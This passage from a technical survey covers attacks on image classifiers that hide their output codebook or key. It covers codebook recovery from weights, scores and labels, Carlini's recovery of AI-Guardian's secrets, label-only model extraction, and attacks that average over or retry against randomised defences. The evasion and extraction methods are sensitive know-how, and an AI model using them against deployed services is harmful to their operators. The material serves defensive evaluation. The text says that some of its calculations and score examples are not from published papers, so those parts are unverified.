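An experiment by Kim, Bargal and colleagues suggests that the attacker should fit a new layer instead of reusing an old one. They started with a network whose owner had trained it to give chosen wrong answers to specially marked images, to prove theft. After they froze its convolutional layers and trained a coded output on top, it gave the chosen wrong answer to only 12.9 per cent of the marked images, compared with 87.8 per cent for a network fine-tuned with a new one-hot layer. The planted errors mostly didn't carry over to the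 coded network. The attack above looks for new errors in the features that the coded layer uses, but nobody appears to have measured how well those errors carry over to it.

A defender can block this attack by training every layer from a random start and keeping all the weights secret. The attacker then has to go back to the transfer attacks.

### Attacks that need no codebook

An attacker may have the whole network, including the coded layer, but not the table for decoding its output. This could happen if the network runs on a customer's phone and the decoder on the company's server. For a picture that the classifier gets right, the clean output $z(x)$ is close to the true codeword, so an attacker who will accept any wrong answer can push the output away from $z(x)$.

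Let $s_j$ be the sign of output $j$ for the clean picture. The attacker looks for the altered picture $x'$ that minimises

$$\sum_j\max\big(s_j\,z_j(x'),\,-c\big).$$

Each term falls as its bit moves towards flipping, and stops falling once the bit has flipped by the margin $c$. The attacker could also maximise the squared distance $\|z(x')-z(x)\|^2$. Its gradient is zero at the original picture, so this attack must start from a random point within the budget. Otherwise the attack never moves, and an evaluator may mistake its failure for robustness in the classifier.

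Pushing the output away from the correct codeword works well against a decoder that always outputs a class. In the seven-bit example, flipping every bit of the codeword for dog gives 1111000, which is seven bits from the dog codeword and three from each of the others. A nearest-codeword decoder must therefore output a wrong class. A decoder with a one-bit threshold rejects the input, which most evaluations count as a success for the defender.

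To get past the threshold, the attacker can use a real picture $x_t$ of the target class as a guide and minimise

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|^2.$$

If the decoder accepts the guide picture, it will normally also accept an output very close to the guide's, so the attacker doesn't need to know any codeword. Averaging the outputs of several guide pictures gives a more reliable target, but that average is already close to the codeword for $t$, so the attacker has in effect begun to recover the codebook.

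An evaluator can measure how much hiding the codebook helps once the weights have leaked by comparing robust accuracy under these attacks with robust accuracy under the strongest white-box attack that uses the codebook, at the same budget.

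## Recovering the codebook or key

An attacker who has the weights or the raw outputs needs about a hundred labelled images to recover the whole codebook. An attacker who sees only scores or labels recovers it more slowly.

### Reading codewords from the weights or raw outputs

Zhao and colleagues argue that there are too many possible codebooks for an attacker to find the right one by guessing, but anyone who can see the output bits can read it directly:

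1. Run several labelled pictures of each class through the network.
2. Round every output to a bit.
3. For each class and each position, keep the bit that most of the pictures produced.

Suppose there are ten classes and 30 bits, and each bit is wrong on 5 per cent of pictures, independently. With 11 pictures per class, the majority is wrong only if at least six of the 11 are:

$$p=\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{11-k}\approx 5.8\times10^{-6}.$$

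The codebook has 300 bits, so the chance of getting any of them wrong is at most $300p$, or about 0.0017. An attacker can therefore copy the whole key with 110 pictures. This calculation and the examples of scores and refusals below do not come from published papers, so readers should check them before relying on them.

The bits of a single network tend to fail together, but this doesn't hurt the attacker. Adding up the 300 chances of error gives an upper limit on the chance of any error, whether or not the bits are related, as long as errors on different pictures are independent. Errors that recur from picture to picture matter more. If the network gets one bit wrong on 30 per cent of dogs, 11 pictures give the wrong majority about 8 per cent of the time, and the attacker needs about 100 pictures to be nearly certain of the bit. If the network gets the bit wrong on most dogs, more pictures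 won't help. But a usable decoder must then accept dogs with that bit wrong, so it will also accept the attacker's slightly incorrect copy of the codeword.

The attacker doesn't need many labels. Outputs for pictures of the same class cluster around one codeword, so one recognisable picture from each cluster is enough to identify its class.

### What scores give away

Some services return a score for every class. If each score is the Hamming distance from the rounded output to that class's codeword, the scores are exactly the distances that an attack adapted to output codes tries to change. The attacker can therefore estimate the attack's gradient by making small changes to the picture and observing the scores, without knowing any codeword.

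The distances also leak the codebook. In the seven-bit code for cat, dog, ship and truck, any two codewords differ in four places. A clear picture of a dog is therefore at distance 0 from dog and 4 from the other three, which reveals nothing about individual bits. Now suppose a small change to the picture flips one output bit:

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dog | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
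| One bit flipped | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Cat and truck have come closer, so their codewords have the opposite bit to dog's in that column. Ship has moved further away, so its bit is the same as dog's. The attacker has learned a complete column of the codebook from one answer, with cat and truck sharing one bit and dog and ship sharing the other. The attacker doesn't learn where the column belongs in the codeword or which pair has the 1s, but neither affects the distances. Repeating this with other small changes reveals more columns, although some bits may be hard to flip on their own.

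Probabilities usually leak less than distances. Verma and Swami's decoder gives a probability of zero to any class whose codeword disagrees overall with the output, which hides how strongly the two disagree. The ratios between the remaining probabilities still carry information about the codewords.

### Labels and refusals

Each answer from a label-only service with ten classes and a refusal carries at most 3.46 bits of information. Shi and colleagues' 200-column codebook contains about 590 bits, so an attacker needs at least 171 answers to recover it completely. The five-bit code in the pseudorandom classifier contains only 22 bits, so recovering it takes at least seven. Real attacks would need far more answers, because most are predictable and carry little information. But these minimums are low enough that key size alone can't protect the key from an attacker who sends thousands of queries.

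If the decoder rounds its outputs to bits, the answer can change only when a bit flips. A decoder that always returns a class corrects the first few flips, so they stay hidden, while one that accepts only an exact match reveals the first flip. A strict rejection threshold therefore catches more failed attacks but exposes the boundaries of individual columns, which lie closer to ordinary pictures. Shi and colleagues' query lemma was meant to show that a single column almost never decides an answer, but a single column always decides it at these boundaries.

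The classifier's answers and refusals can also reveal how far apart two codewords are. In the five-bit code with two ones per codeword, suppose dog is 11000, cat is 10100 and truck is 00110. Gradually blending a dog into a cat flips two bits. After the first flip, the string is 10000 or 11100, and the classifier refuses because neither is a codeword. Blending a dog into a truck flips four bits and may pass through 10100, where the classifier answers "cat". If a third class appears during a blend, this suggests that the two codewords have no 1 in common.

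An attacker who correctly sorted all 45 pairs of classes would know the whole codebook except for the order of the five bits, which doesn't affect the decoder's answers. Real blends would give less reliable evidence, because the network may classify a picture between a dog and a truck as a cat. The pseudorandom classifier also combines several networks with different codebooks. Nobody appears to have measured how much information refusals leak in practice.

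### AI-Guardian

The best-documented recovery of a classifier's key concerns AI-Guardian, a defence published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2024) explain in a poster, *AI-Guardian*, that the defence uses a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a network learns in training and shows only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Usually an attacker plants the backdoor, but here the defender plants it and adds the trigger to every input.

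The defence has three secrets: a mask $M$ of 0s and 1s, a pattern $Z$ and a permutation $P$ of the class labels. The server keeps the pixels where the mask is 1 and replaces the rest with the pattern:

$$t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z.$$

The defender trains the network $f$ to give the correct class $y$ for an ordinary picture and the permuted class $P(y)$ for a picture with the trigger. The server then undoes the permutation and returns

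$$g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big).$$

The permutation is a very simple hidden codebook, in which the defender assigns the ordinary one-hot codewords to the classes in a secret order. Zhu, Zhang and Chen found that the trigger usually overrides an adversarial change. They report that the defence cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3 to 3.2 per cent and reduced accuracy on unchanged inputs by 0.9 per cent. They also state that neither existing tools for detecting backdoors nor attacks that reconstruct inputs from a model could recover the trigger. The poster lists two limitations: the defender must keep the trigger secure, and the method has no theoretical guarantee.

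In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recovered all three secrets. Under the defence's threat model, the attacker has the weights of $f$ and can see the logits that the defended server returns, but doesn't know the trigger or the permutation. Carlini worked on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, and recovered one secret at a time.

To find the mask, the attacker sent the server 785 queries, first a black image and then 784 images with one bright pixel each. If a bright pixel left the logits exactly as they were for the black image, the server was discarding that pixel.

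Carlini recovered the permutation without any queries. The network has learned to output $P(y)$ when a picture of class $y$ contains the trigger, so it is unusually easy to push pictures of class $y$ towards $P(y)$. For every pair of classes, he ran ten steps of gradient descent on $f$ to look for a single change that would get many pictures of one class classified as the other. Taking the easiest target for each class $y$ as $P(y)$ gave the permutation.

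Only the pattern was then missing. Carlini adjusted a guess $Z'$ until the published network gave the same logits as the server:

$$\min_{Z'}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big\|g(x)-P^{-1}\big(f(M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z')\big)\Big\|.$$

Here $g$ and $f$ stand for logits. Each query returns ten numbers, so he estimates that 78 queries are needed for the 784 pixels. He could reuse the answers from the mask search, so recovering the whole key still took only 785 queries.

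Carlini tested each step on 100 networks with random secrets, and it worked perfectly every time. Once he had the key, he could run an ordinary gradient attack on the complete defence. On the official models, at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25, the attack produced the chosen wrong class 92 per cent of the time and reduced accuracy to zero. He says robustness fell from a claimed 98 per cent to 8 per cent. The 8 per cent is apparently the share of targeted attacks that failed, since accuracy was zero.

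The defence's designers gave Carlini their source code and discussed the defence with him, and he says they acknowledged that his attack works. Their claim about existing tools may still be correct, because those tools look for a trigger in the network alone, which Carlini agrees is difficult in general. His attack was easier because he could compare the network's answers with those of the defended server.

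In the original evaluation, attackers succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time even when they could change every pixel by 2.0, twice the full range of brightness. Such a low success rate is a sure sign that the attacks were faulty. The evaluation also did not include any attempt to extract the secret through queries.

Returning only labels would have made the mask harder to find, since one bright pixel rarely changes the predicted digit, but it would not have protected the permutation, which Carlini read from the published weights. He also developed an attack that sent no queries, and reports that it worked well, though not as well as the one he published.

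### Computing the weights from the answers

AI-Guardian's threat model assumes that the attacker has the network's weights, and anyone with the weights can recover the codebook from 110 pictures. A defender who keeps the weights on a server therefore also needs to consider whether an attacker can compute them from the server's answers.

Cryptographers have studied attacks that recover a network's weights from its outputs since 2020, mostly on networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. The network's output is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the pixels until a neuron switches on or off, which changes the slope. An attacker who can see raw outputs searches for these changes. For a neuron in the first layer, the change in slope is proportional to the neuron's weights. The attacker groups the measurements by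 neuron, combines them and works out the missing signs. Once one layer is known, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the next and repeat the process.

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but the border between two classes also consists of flat pieces that bend where a neuron switches. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used these bends to extract complete trained networks. Their attack finds a point on a border by binary search, follows the border to a bend and measures the border's direction on both sides of the bend. An earlier method could find the neurons' signs in theory, but it needed many extra queries, and its tests on trained networks used the networks' internal values. The new method finds the signs by comparing border directions that the attacker has already measured, so it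 needs no further queries.

Ito and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 784 inputs and 16 neurons per hidden layer. It needed about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each with six. It recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies agreed with the originals on at least 98 per cent of 100,000 inputs, but these were random noise rather than images.

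These networks have only about 14,000 weights, whereas image classifiers often have millions. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, that the network is fully connected, and that the server accepts any numbers as input and calculates with high precision.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, extended label-only extraction to convolutional networks with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. They recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, in about 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack that used raw outputs needed about 164 million queries for the same layers. Hiding the scores therefore increased the number of queries about 13 times, though this comparison is rough because the attacks also differ in other ways.

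Deeper layers of fully connected networks were harder to recover. In a network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, Chen and colleagues recovered the weights of the first two layers, up to their signs, but only 26 neurons of the third. They also attacked a network with 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second. However, they used the network's gradients to find the points where neurons switch, so this result doesn't show what queries alone could achieve.

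Defences against extraction have so far done poorly. Kurian and Aysu's TraintoDefend (2025) trains neurons to have similar weights, which is intended to make them switch together and confuse the attacker's measurements. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons rarely switched together when the attacker took small steps. The existing attack had failed because it grouped the measurements badly. With 784 inputs, it treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if as few as ten coordinates agreed.

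Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares all the coordinates the two measurements share, along with each neuron's bias (the constant added to its weighted sum). Recovery of the first layer rose from zero to 100 per cent on six small MNIST networks with eight to 64 neurons per layer. The attack used raw outputs. It did not extract the remaining layers, but TraintoDefend recommends protecting only the first.

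None of these attacks targets a classifier with a hidden codebook. For one simple design, though, the codebook adds no obstacle. Suppose the last layer computes $z=Wh+b$ from the features $h$, the codewords consist of 1s and −1s, and the decoder picks the class with the largest dot product $C_k\cdot z$ without squeezing, rounding or refusing. The class scores are then

$$Cz=(CW)h+Cb,$$

which is an ordinary last layer with one output per class. An attacker who extracts this combined layer can run gradient attacks on the copy without ever separating $C$ from $W$. Squeezing the outputs would bend the borders between classes into curves, and refusals would add new borders, so the published attacks would need changes.

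### Slowing recovery down

A defender can return only labels, limit queries or replace the key. Returning only labels requires no extra computation and prevents an attacker from reading columns directly from the distances, but users lose the confidence scores, which some need to decide when a person should check the answer. The LeNet-5 figures suggest that withholding the scores slows extraction by about a factor of ten, which matters only if the attack already required substantial resources. Rounding the scores is a weaker compromise, and Wu and colleagues cite an attack that overcame it by taking larger steps between queries.

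A query limit slows every attack that uses queries, but it also restricts customers with many pictures to classify, and an attacker can open several accounts. The next table shows how long different attacks would take if each account could send 1,000 queries a day.

| Attack | Queries | One account | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Guardian's key, with scores | 785 | Less than a day | One query each at most |
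| Labels for training a substitute | 2,000 | 2 days | Two queries each |
| LeNet-5's convolutional layers, labels only | 2.1 billion | 5,700 years | 5.7 years |
| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons, labels only | 5.3 billion | 14,600 years | 14.6 years |

A reasonable query limit therefore makes exact extraction impractical but hardly affects attacks that need fewer queries. The figure of 2,000 labels comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, and those labels give the attacker a substitute model rather than the codebook.

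The server can also accept only standard image files, in which the smallest possible change to a pixel is one brightness level, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues measured neurons with steps of less than 0.0001, and Ito and colleagues' attack may send values outside the normal range of brightness. The restriction would block both attacks as published, with almost no effect on the server's users. Attackers might adapt by using larger steps, as they did against rounded outputs. The restriction wouldn't have stopped Carlini, whose queries were valid images, although a server could easily have detected hundreds of black pictures with one bright pixel each.

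Replacing the key makes the attacker's knowledge of the old codebook useless, but the retraining can take a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues' ensemble would need 200 new networks. A defender can train replacements in advance and switch to them on a fixed schedule if the procedure for drawing a new key is well defined. AI-Guardian also failed this requirement. Carlini notes that its designers never specified the set of possible triggers and only suggested trying different patterns.

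How often the key needs replacing depends on the fastest attack that the other measures do not prevent. If the attacker needs $q$ queries, has $a$ accounts and can send $r$ queries a day from each, the key lasts about $q/(ar)$ days. Monthly replacement would interrupt the billion-query extractions in the table long before they finished, but it would come too late to stop an attack that needs 785 queries.

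Retraining only the output layer takes much less computation than retraining the whole network, but is much less effective. An attacker who has extracted the earlier layers can keep using them, and anyone who can see the raw outputs needs only another 110 images to recover the new codebook. A full replacement should therefore start from new random weights.

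## Drawing the encoding afresh at each query

A server can choose its codebook at random for each query, instead of replacing it on a schedule, so that the attacker has no fixed codebook to recover.

Since a new codebook normally requires retraining, the defender has to prepare the encodings in advance. The defender can train several networks, each with its own codebook, and pick one at random for each query. Another option is to train a pool of binary classifiers, such as one for each of the 511 ways to split ten classes, and use a random 200 of them for each query. Keeping one network and one codebook and adding noise to the outputs or scores takes much less computation.

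None of the published defences discussed below draws a whole codebook for each query. They randomise the input, the network's internal values or the scores, so they provide only indirect evidence about codebooks.

### Averaging out the noise

Drawing a new random encoding at each query makes gradients unreliable. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient for one draw, but the next draw may give a different one. An attacker who sees only scores has a harder time, because they must estimate the gradient by comparing two scores that differ very little, and the encoding changes between the two queries.

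Suppose each score carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the attacker nudges one pixel value up and down by 0.01. The error in the estimated slope is about 3.5, far larger than a true slope of 0.5. Repeating both queries 100 times and averaging the results reduces the error to 0.35. Doing this for all 3,072 values of a small colour image takes 614,400 queries per step instead of 6,144.

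The standard reply is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues use against random defences. The attacker looks for a change δ that works well on average over the random choice $r$:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim R}\big[L(F_r(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $n$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[L(F_r(x+\delta),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(F_{r_i}(x+\delta),y).$$

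Unlike averaging over unknown keys, this needs no extra training, and each new draw costs only one more pass through the network.

If the draws are independent, averaging $n$ of them divides the noise by $\sqrt n$. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is 0.2, and single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so what matters is how often the sign is right. With normally distributed noise, the figures are:

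| Gradients averaged | Remaining noise | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 58% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 98% |

Even one draw per step moves the pixel in the right direction slightly more often than not, and these moves add up over many small steps.

Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off some neurons in every layer, by averaging ten gradients at each step. The defence's designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. The averaged attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9 per cent at ε = 0.015 and to zero at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues then counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10 per cent, so for most images the same change fooled the network on nearly every random draw.

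*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for three defences that randomise the input. Adaptive attacks defeated all three. More randomness forced the attacker to take more steps or make larger changes to the input, but only the need for larger changes counts as a gain in robustness.

An attacker who has the weights can run the network without the noise added to its outputs, so they don't need to average over that noise. Output noise can therefore only help on a server that keeps its weights secret.

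### Trying again

Fresh randomness also gives the attacker a new chance with every query. If an altered image fools the classifier with probability $q$ on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

If the encoding is drawn independently at each query and an adversarial image fools the model with probability $q$ each time, an attacker who submits the image $n$ times succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.1$ and 20 tries, this is 0.88. A test that sends each image once would show 90 per cent accuracy for such images.

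An attacker can resend the same image to a randomised classifier until one of the random draws misclassifies it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the label from each try, not gradients or scores. Resending the image to a deterministic classifier achieves nothing, because the answer is the same every time.

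One experiment measured the effect of drawing fresh noise for each prediction in randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the network's answers. The experiment classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and divided the answers into groups, each representing one prediction. A second version used the same noise for every prediction. The random version lost accuracy as the number of tries grew and was less robust than the fixed one, even with the 100 copies per vote used by the designers of randomised smoothing.

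They argue that a random classifier that is right with probability $p$ on each try stays right through $N$ tries with probability $p^N$, which is never more than the accuracy of the fixed version. This holds on average over many images but not for every image, because an unlucky fixed draw may always get a particular image wrong when the random version would sometimes get it right.

Sharad and colleagues' definition of security excludes repeated attempts, because it allows only one altered version of each starting image. A real server could approximate this rule by deriving its random draw of the encoding from a keyed hash of the image, so that the same image always gets the same draw. But an attacker could get a new draw by changing one pixel by one brightness level, so the server would also have to recognise near-copies.

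### Robustness without the randomness

Lucas and colleagues also tested how much of the protection comes from randomness. They fixed the random seed in three defences and ran PGD against the fixed and random versions. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust when each vote used at least about five noisy copies. Robustness was also nearly identical for a defence that adds noise and then changes the image to raise its likelihood under a trained model.

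DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with an image-generating model, was a partial exception. It kept 88 per cent accuracy with fresh noise and 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern. It kept 83 per cent with two patterns used in turn, and was as robust with three as with fresh noise. An attacker could easily average over two or three known patterns, so the difference may reflect an attack that didn't average properly.

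Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, which no longer holds if the seed is fixed and the attacker knows the noise. In the tests, however, knowing the noise hardly helped the attacker.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a more general way to remove the randomness. The defender makes several random draws in advance, uses the same draws for every input and takes a majority vote over the resulting answers. With enough draws, the error of this deterministic classifier under attack is very probably close to that of the random one. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options the attacker has. For codebooks, this would mean training several networks with different random tables and using all of them for every image.

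A deterministic classifier is also easier to test. Lucas and colleagues searched small slices of the space around each image, of up to six dimensions, by trying every point on a grid. On a defence already known to mask gradients, the grid search found an adversarial example for 95 per cent of the images on which any method succeeded, whereas one run of PGD found one for only 63 per cent. On an undefended network, the figures were 98 and 92 per cent. A designer who prefers to redraw the encoding at each query can still publish a version with a fixed encoding for this kind of test.

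### Random logit scaling

Defences that change only the scores have a narrower aim, which is to stop attacks that learn from small differences in confidence. In July 2026, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh published one called *Random Logit Scaling*. For each query, the server multiplies all the logits by one random number $m$, drawn evenly from a range such as 0.5 to 1,000. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the original probabilities of two classes, the new ones satisfy

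$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

If two classes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the higher probability becomes 0.55 when $m$ is 0.5 and 0.98 when $m$ is 10. The order of the classes never changes, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

The next table gives the success rates (in per cent) of five score-based attacks on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.05. Each attack could send up to 10,000 queries per image. NES, Bandit and ZO-signSGD estimate gradients, SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradients, and Square tries random changes and keeps those that help.

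| Attack | No defence | Random noise on the input | Scaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5 | 88.4 | 73.0 |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.6 | 75.5 | 65.4 |
| Square | 100 | 79.0 | 43.1 |
| SignHunter | 100 | 60.3 | 17.9 |
| Bandit | 100 | 54.9 | 1.6 |

The input noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Successful Square attacks took an average of 115 queries without a defence and 92 with scaled logits. The defence stopped Square on the harder images, but Square still succeeded quickly on the easy ones. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the budget to 0.1, Square succeeded on 85 per cent of images, in an average of 38 queries.

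They also tested an attacker who sends each image several times and averages the answers. The table gives Square's success rate in per cent.

| Defence | 1 answer | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 10 | 40.5 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 62.5 | 72.2 | 74.1 |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 75.7 | 70.1 | 73.2 |
| Weaker noise on the input | 56.8 | 77.4 | 82.7 | 97.0 | 92.8 | 83.7 |

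Attackers who averaged 25 answers defeated the wider range on three-quarters of the images. A successful attack then took about 890 queries, nearly eight times as many as without a defence. The sudden jump between 10 and 25 answers may have causes other than averaging, because the last three columns come from a separate test on fewer images. The figures also vary somewhat between tests. Without averaging, Square succeeded on 43 per cent of images in a test of 1,000 and on 53 per cent in a test of all 10,000.

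An attacker can probably do better than averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits and knows how the defence works. Suppose the true logits are 6, 4 and 1. With $m = 0.5$ the server returns 3, 2 and 0.5, and with $m = 10$ it returns 60, 40 and 10. In both cases, the gap between the top two logits divided by the gap between the highest and the lowest is 0.4. This ratio doesn't depend on $m$, and it reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie. The attacker can therefore minimise it with one query per candidate image, without averaging.

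The same trick works on probabilities, because the logarithm of $p_i'/p_j'$ is $m$ times the difference between the two logits. It fails only if a large $m$ makes the server round the smaller probabilities to zero. Dashtbani and colleagues didn't test this attack, so nobody should rely on the success rates above until someone does.

They did show how an attacker can get round AAA, an earlier defence that distorts scores without using randomness. AAA adjusts the logits so that the attacker's loss follows a wave, with false low points where a search gets stuck. Their attack reverses direction whenever it has made no progress for several steps. This raised the Square attack's success rate from 46 to 81 per cent, but increased the average number of queries from 115 to 2,946.

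Random logit scaling doesn't affect attackers who use only labels, since it never changes the label. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that label-only attacks need thousands of queries rather than dozens. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so the defence can't be stronger than a service that returns only labels. The defence makes sense only if customers need scores, but it also makes those scores less reliable. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 2.7 to between 4.0 and 4.5 percentage points.

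### When a random classifier beats a fixed one

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) makes the theoretical case for randomness. It describes a game with two classes, in which the defender picks one of several classifiers at random for each input. The attacker knows the probabilities but not which classifier was picked. It tries to cause as many errors as possible on average, and incurs a penalty λ for every image it changes.

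Mixing any deterministic classifier with a second one provably lowers the risk under attack if the second is the best response to the optimal attack on the first. The proof requires the first classifier to keep a weight above both λ and 1 − λ, and it assumes that the attacker does not randomise.

The theorem depends heavily on the penalty for changing an image. The second classifier's weight has to be below λ, so that the penalty for a change that fools only that classifier exceeds the attacker's gain. As the penalty approaches zero, so does the weight. Tests of robust accuracy normally don't penalise the attacker for changing an image, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

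Pinot and colleagues also built such a mixture for CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network answered 80 per cent of the time, and a network trained on adversarial examples against it answered the rest. They reported 55 per cent accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42 per cent for adversarial training alone. If the first network is as robust as the adversarially trained one in the comparison, an attacker who targeted only the first network would reduce accuracy to at most 0.8 × 42 + 20 = 53.6 per cent, even if the second network never made a mistake. In that case, the adaptive attack was weaker than this simpler one, and the true accuracy is lower than reported.

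In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023), Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues revisited whether randomisation makes classifiers more robust to adversarial examples. The answer depends on which deterministic classifiers the defender can build, and the reasoning is short enough to check by hand.

A defender limited to a fixed set of trained networks can still benefit from choosing among them at random. For example, two networks might each fail under attack on the same 60 per cent of images, with no single change to an image fooling both. Choosing between them at random halves the attacker's success rate to 30 per cent. In general, let $A$ be the networks' average error when the attacker can tailor a change to each, and $B$ their average error when the attacker must use the same change against all of them. The mixture beats its best member if $A-B$ is larger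 than the difference between the average member's error and the best member's.

If the defender can build any classifier, a random classifier for two classes cannot beat the best deterministic one. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier assigns $x$ to class 1. A deterministic classifier can choose class 1 whenever $\eta(x)$ exceeds a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the best attack on an image of class 1 lowers $\eta$ to 0.7. The random classifier is then wrong 30 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of the possible thresholds, those from 0.7 up, give the wrong answer. The same holds for images of class 0. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers therefore have the same error rate as the random one, so at least one of them does no worse.

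With three classes, a randomised classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one. For example, three images of different classes might lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with an attack budget that just reaches the midpoint of each side. A deterministic classifier has to assign each midpoint to one class, so at most one of the three images is safe and its robust accuracy is at most one-third. A classifier that tosses a coin at each midpoint gets every image right half the time. But an attacker who may try twice reduces the random classifier's accuracy to one-quarter, while the deterministic one stays at one-third.

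The same restriction applies to the bounds in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021), which measure the expected error over one random draw. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input, a change of $L_2$ size $a$ can lower accuracy by at most

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $a = 0.5$ and σ = 0.5, that is 38 percentage points. The bound holds because the noisy versions of the original and the altered image overlap, and no network can tell them apart where they do. Noise on the outputs gives no such guarantee, since a small change to the image may already have moved the outputs a long way before the noise arrives.

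### Fresh draws and a hidden code together

Fresh randomness can protect a fixed secret from attacks that check whether two outputs are identical. Carlini found AI-Guardian's mask by checking which pixels he could alter without changing the logits, and adding independent noise to each logit would have made that test unreliable. Random logit scaling would not have prevented the attack, because he could have divided each set of logits by its overall size before comparing them.

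Noise on the labels is easier for an attacker to deal with. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker sends each probe several times and discards those that get inconsistent answers. This raised its success rate by 16.7 per cent. The remaining images are those on which most draws agree, and they are the most useful for training a substitute model. If each draw uses a different codebook, the substitute learns what the codebooks have in common, which also makes an attack transfer between them.

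Repeated tries matter even more for codebooks. With Shi and colleagues' code of 200 random columns, a change to the image that fails to flip 20 per cent of the networks it needs to flip makes the decoder accept the wrong class for about 0.35 per cent of codebooks. Resending the image doesn't improve those odds against one hidden codebook, but if the server draws 200 new columns for each query, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries.

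If the server used all 511 networks every time, the same change would leave about 51 wrong signs, twice as many as the decoder tolerates, and the server would refuse every try. Drawing 200 columns saves more than half the computation but is less secure in this case. With random draws, a leak does less harm than with a single hidden codebook, because an attacker who obtains all the networks still can't predict the next draw.

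Fresh draws are therefore most useful when failed tries carry a penalty for the attacker. If the server in this example closed an account after ten refusals, an attacker with one account would have about a 3 per cent chance of success. With 20 accounts, the chance would be back to 50 per cent.
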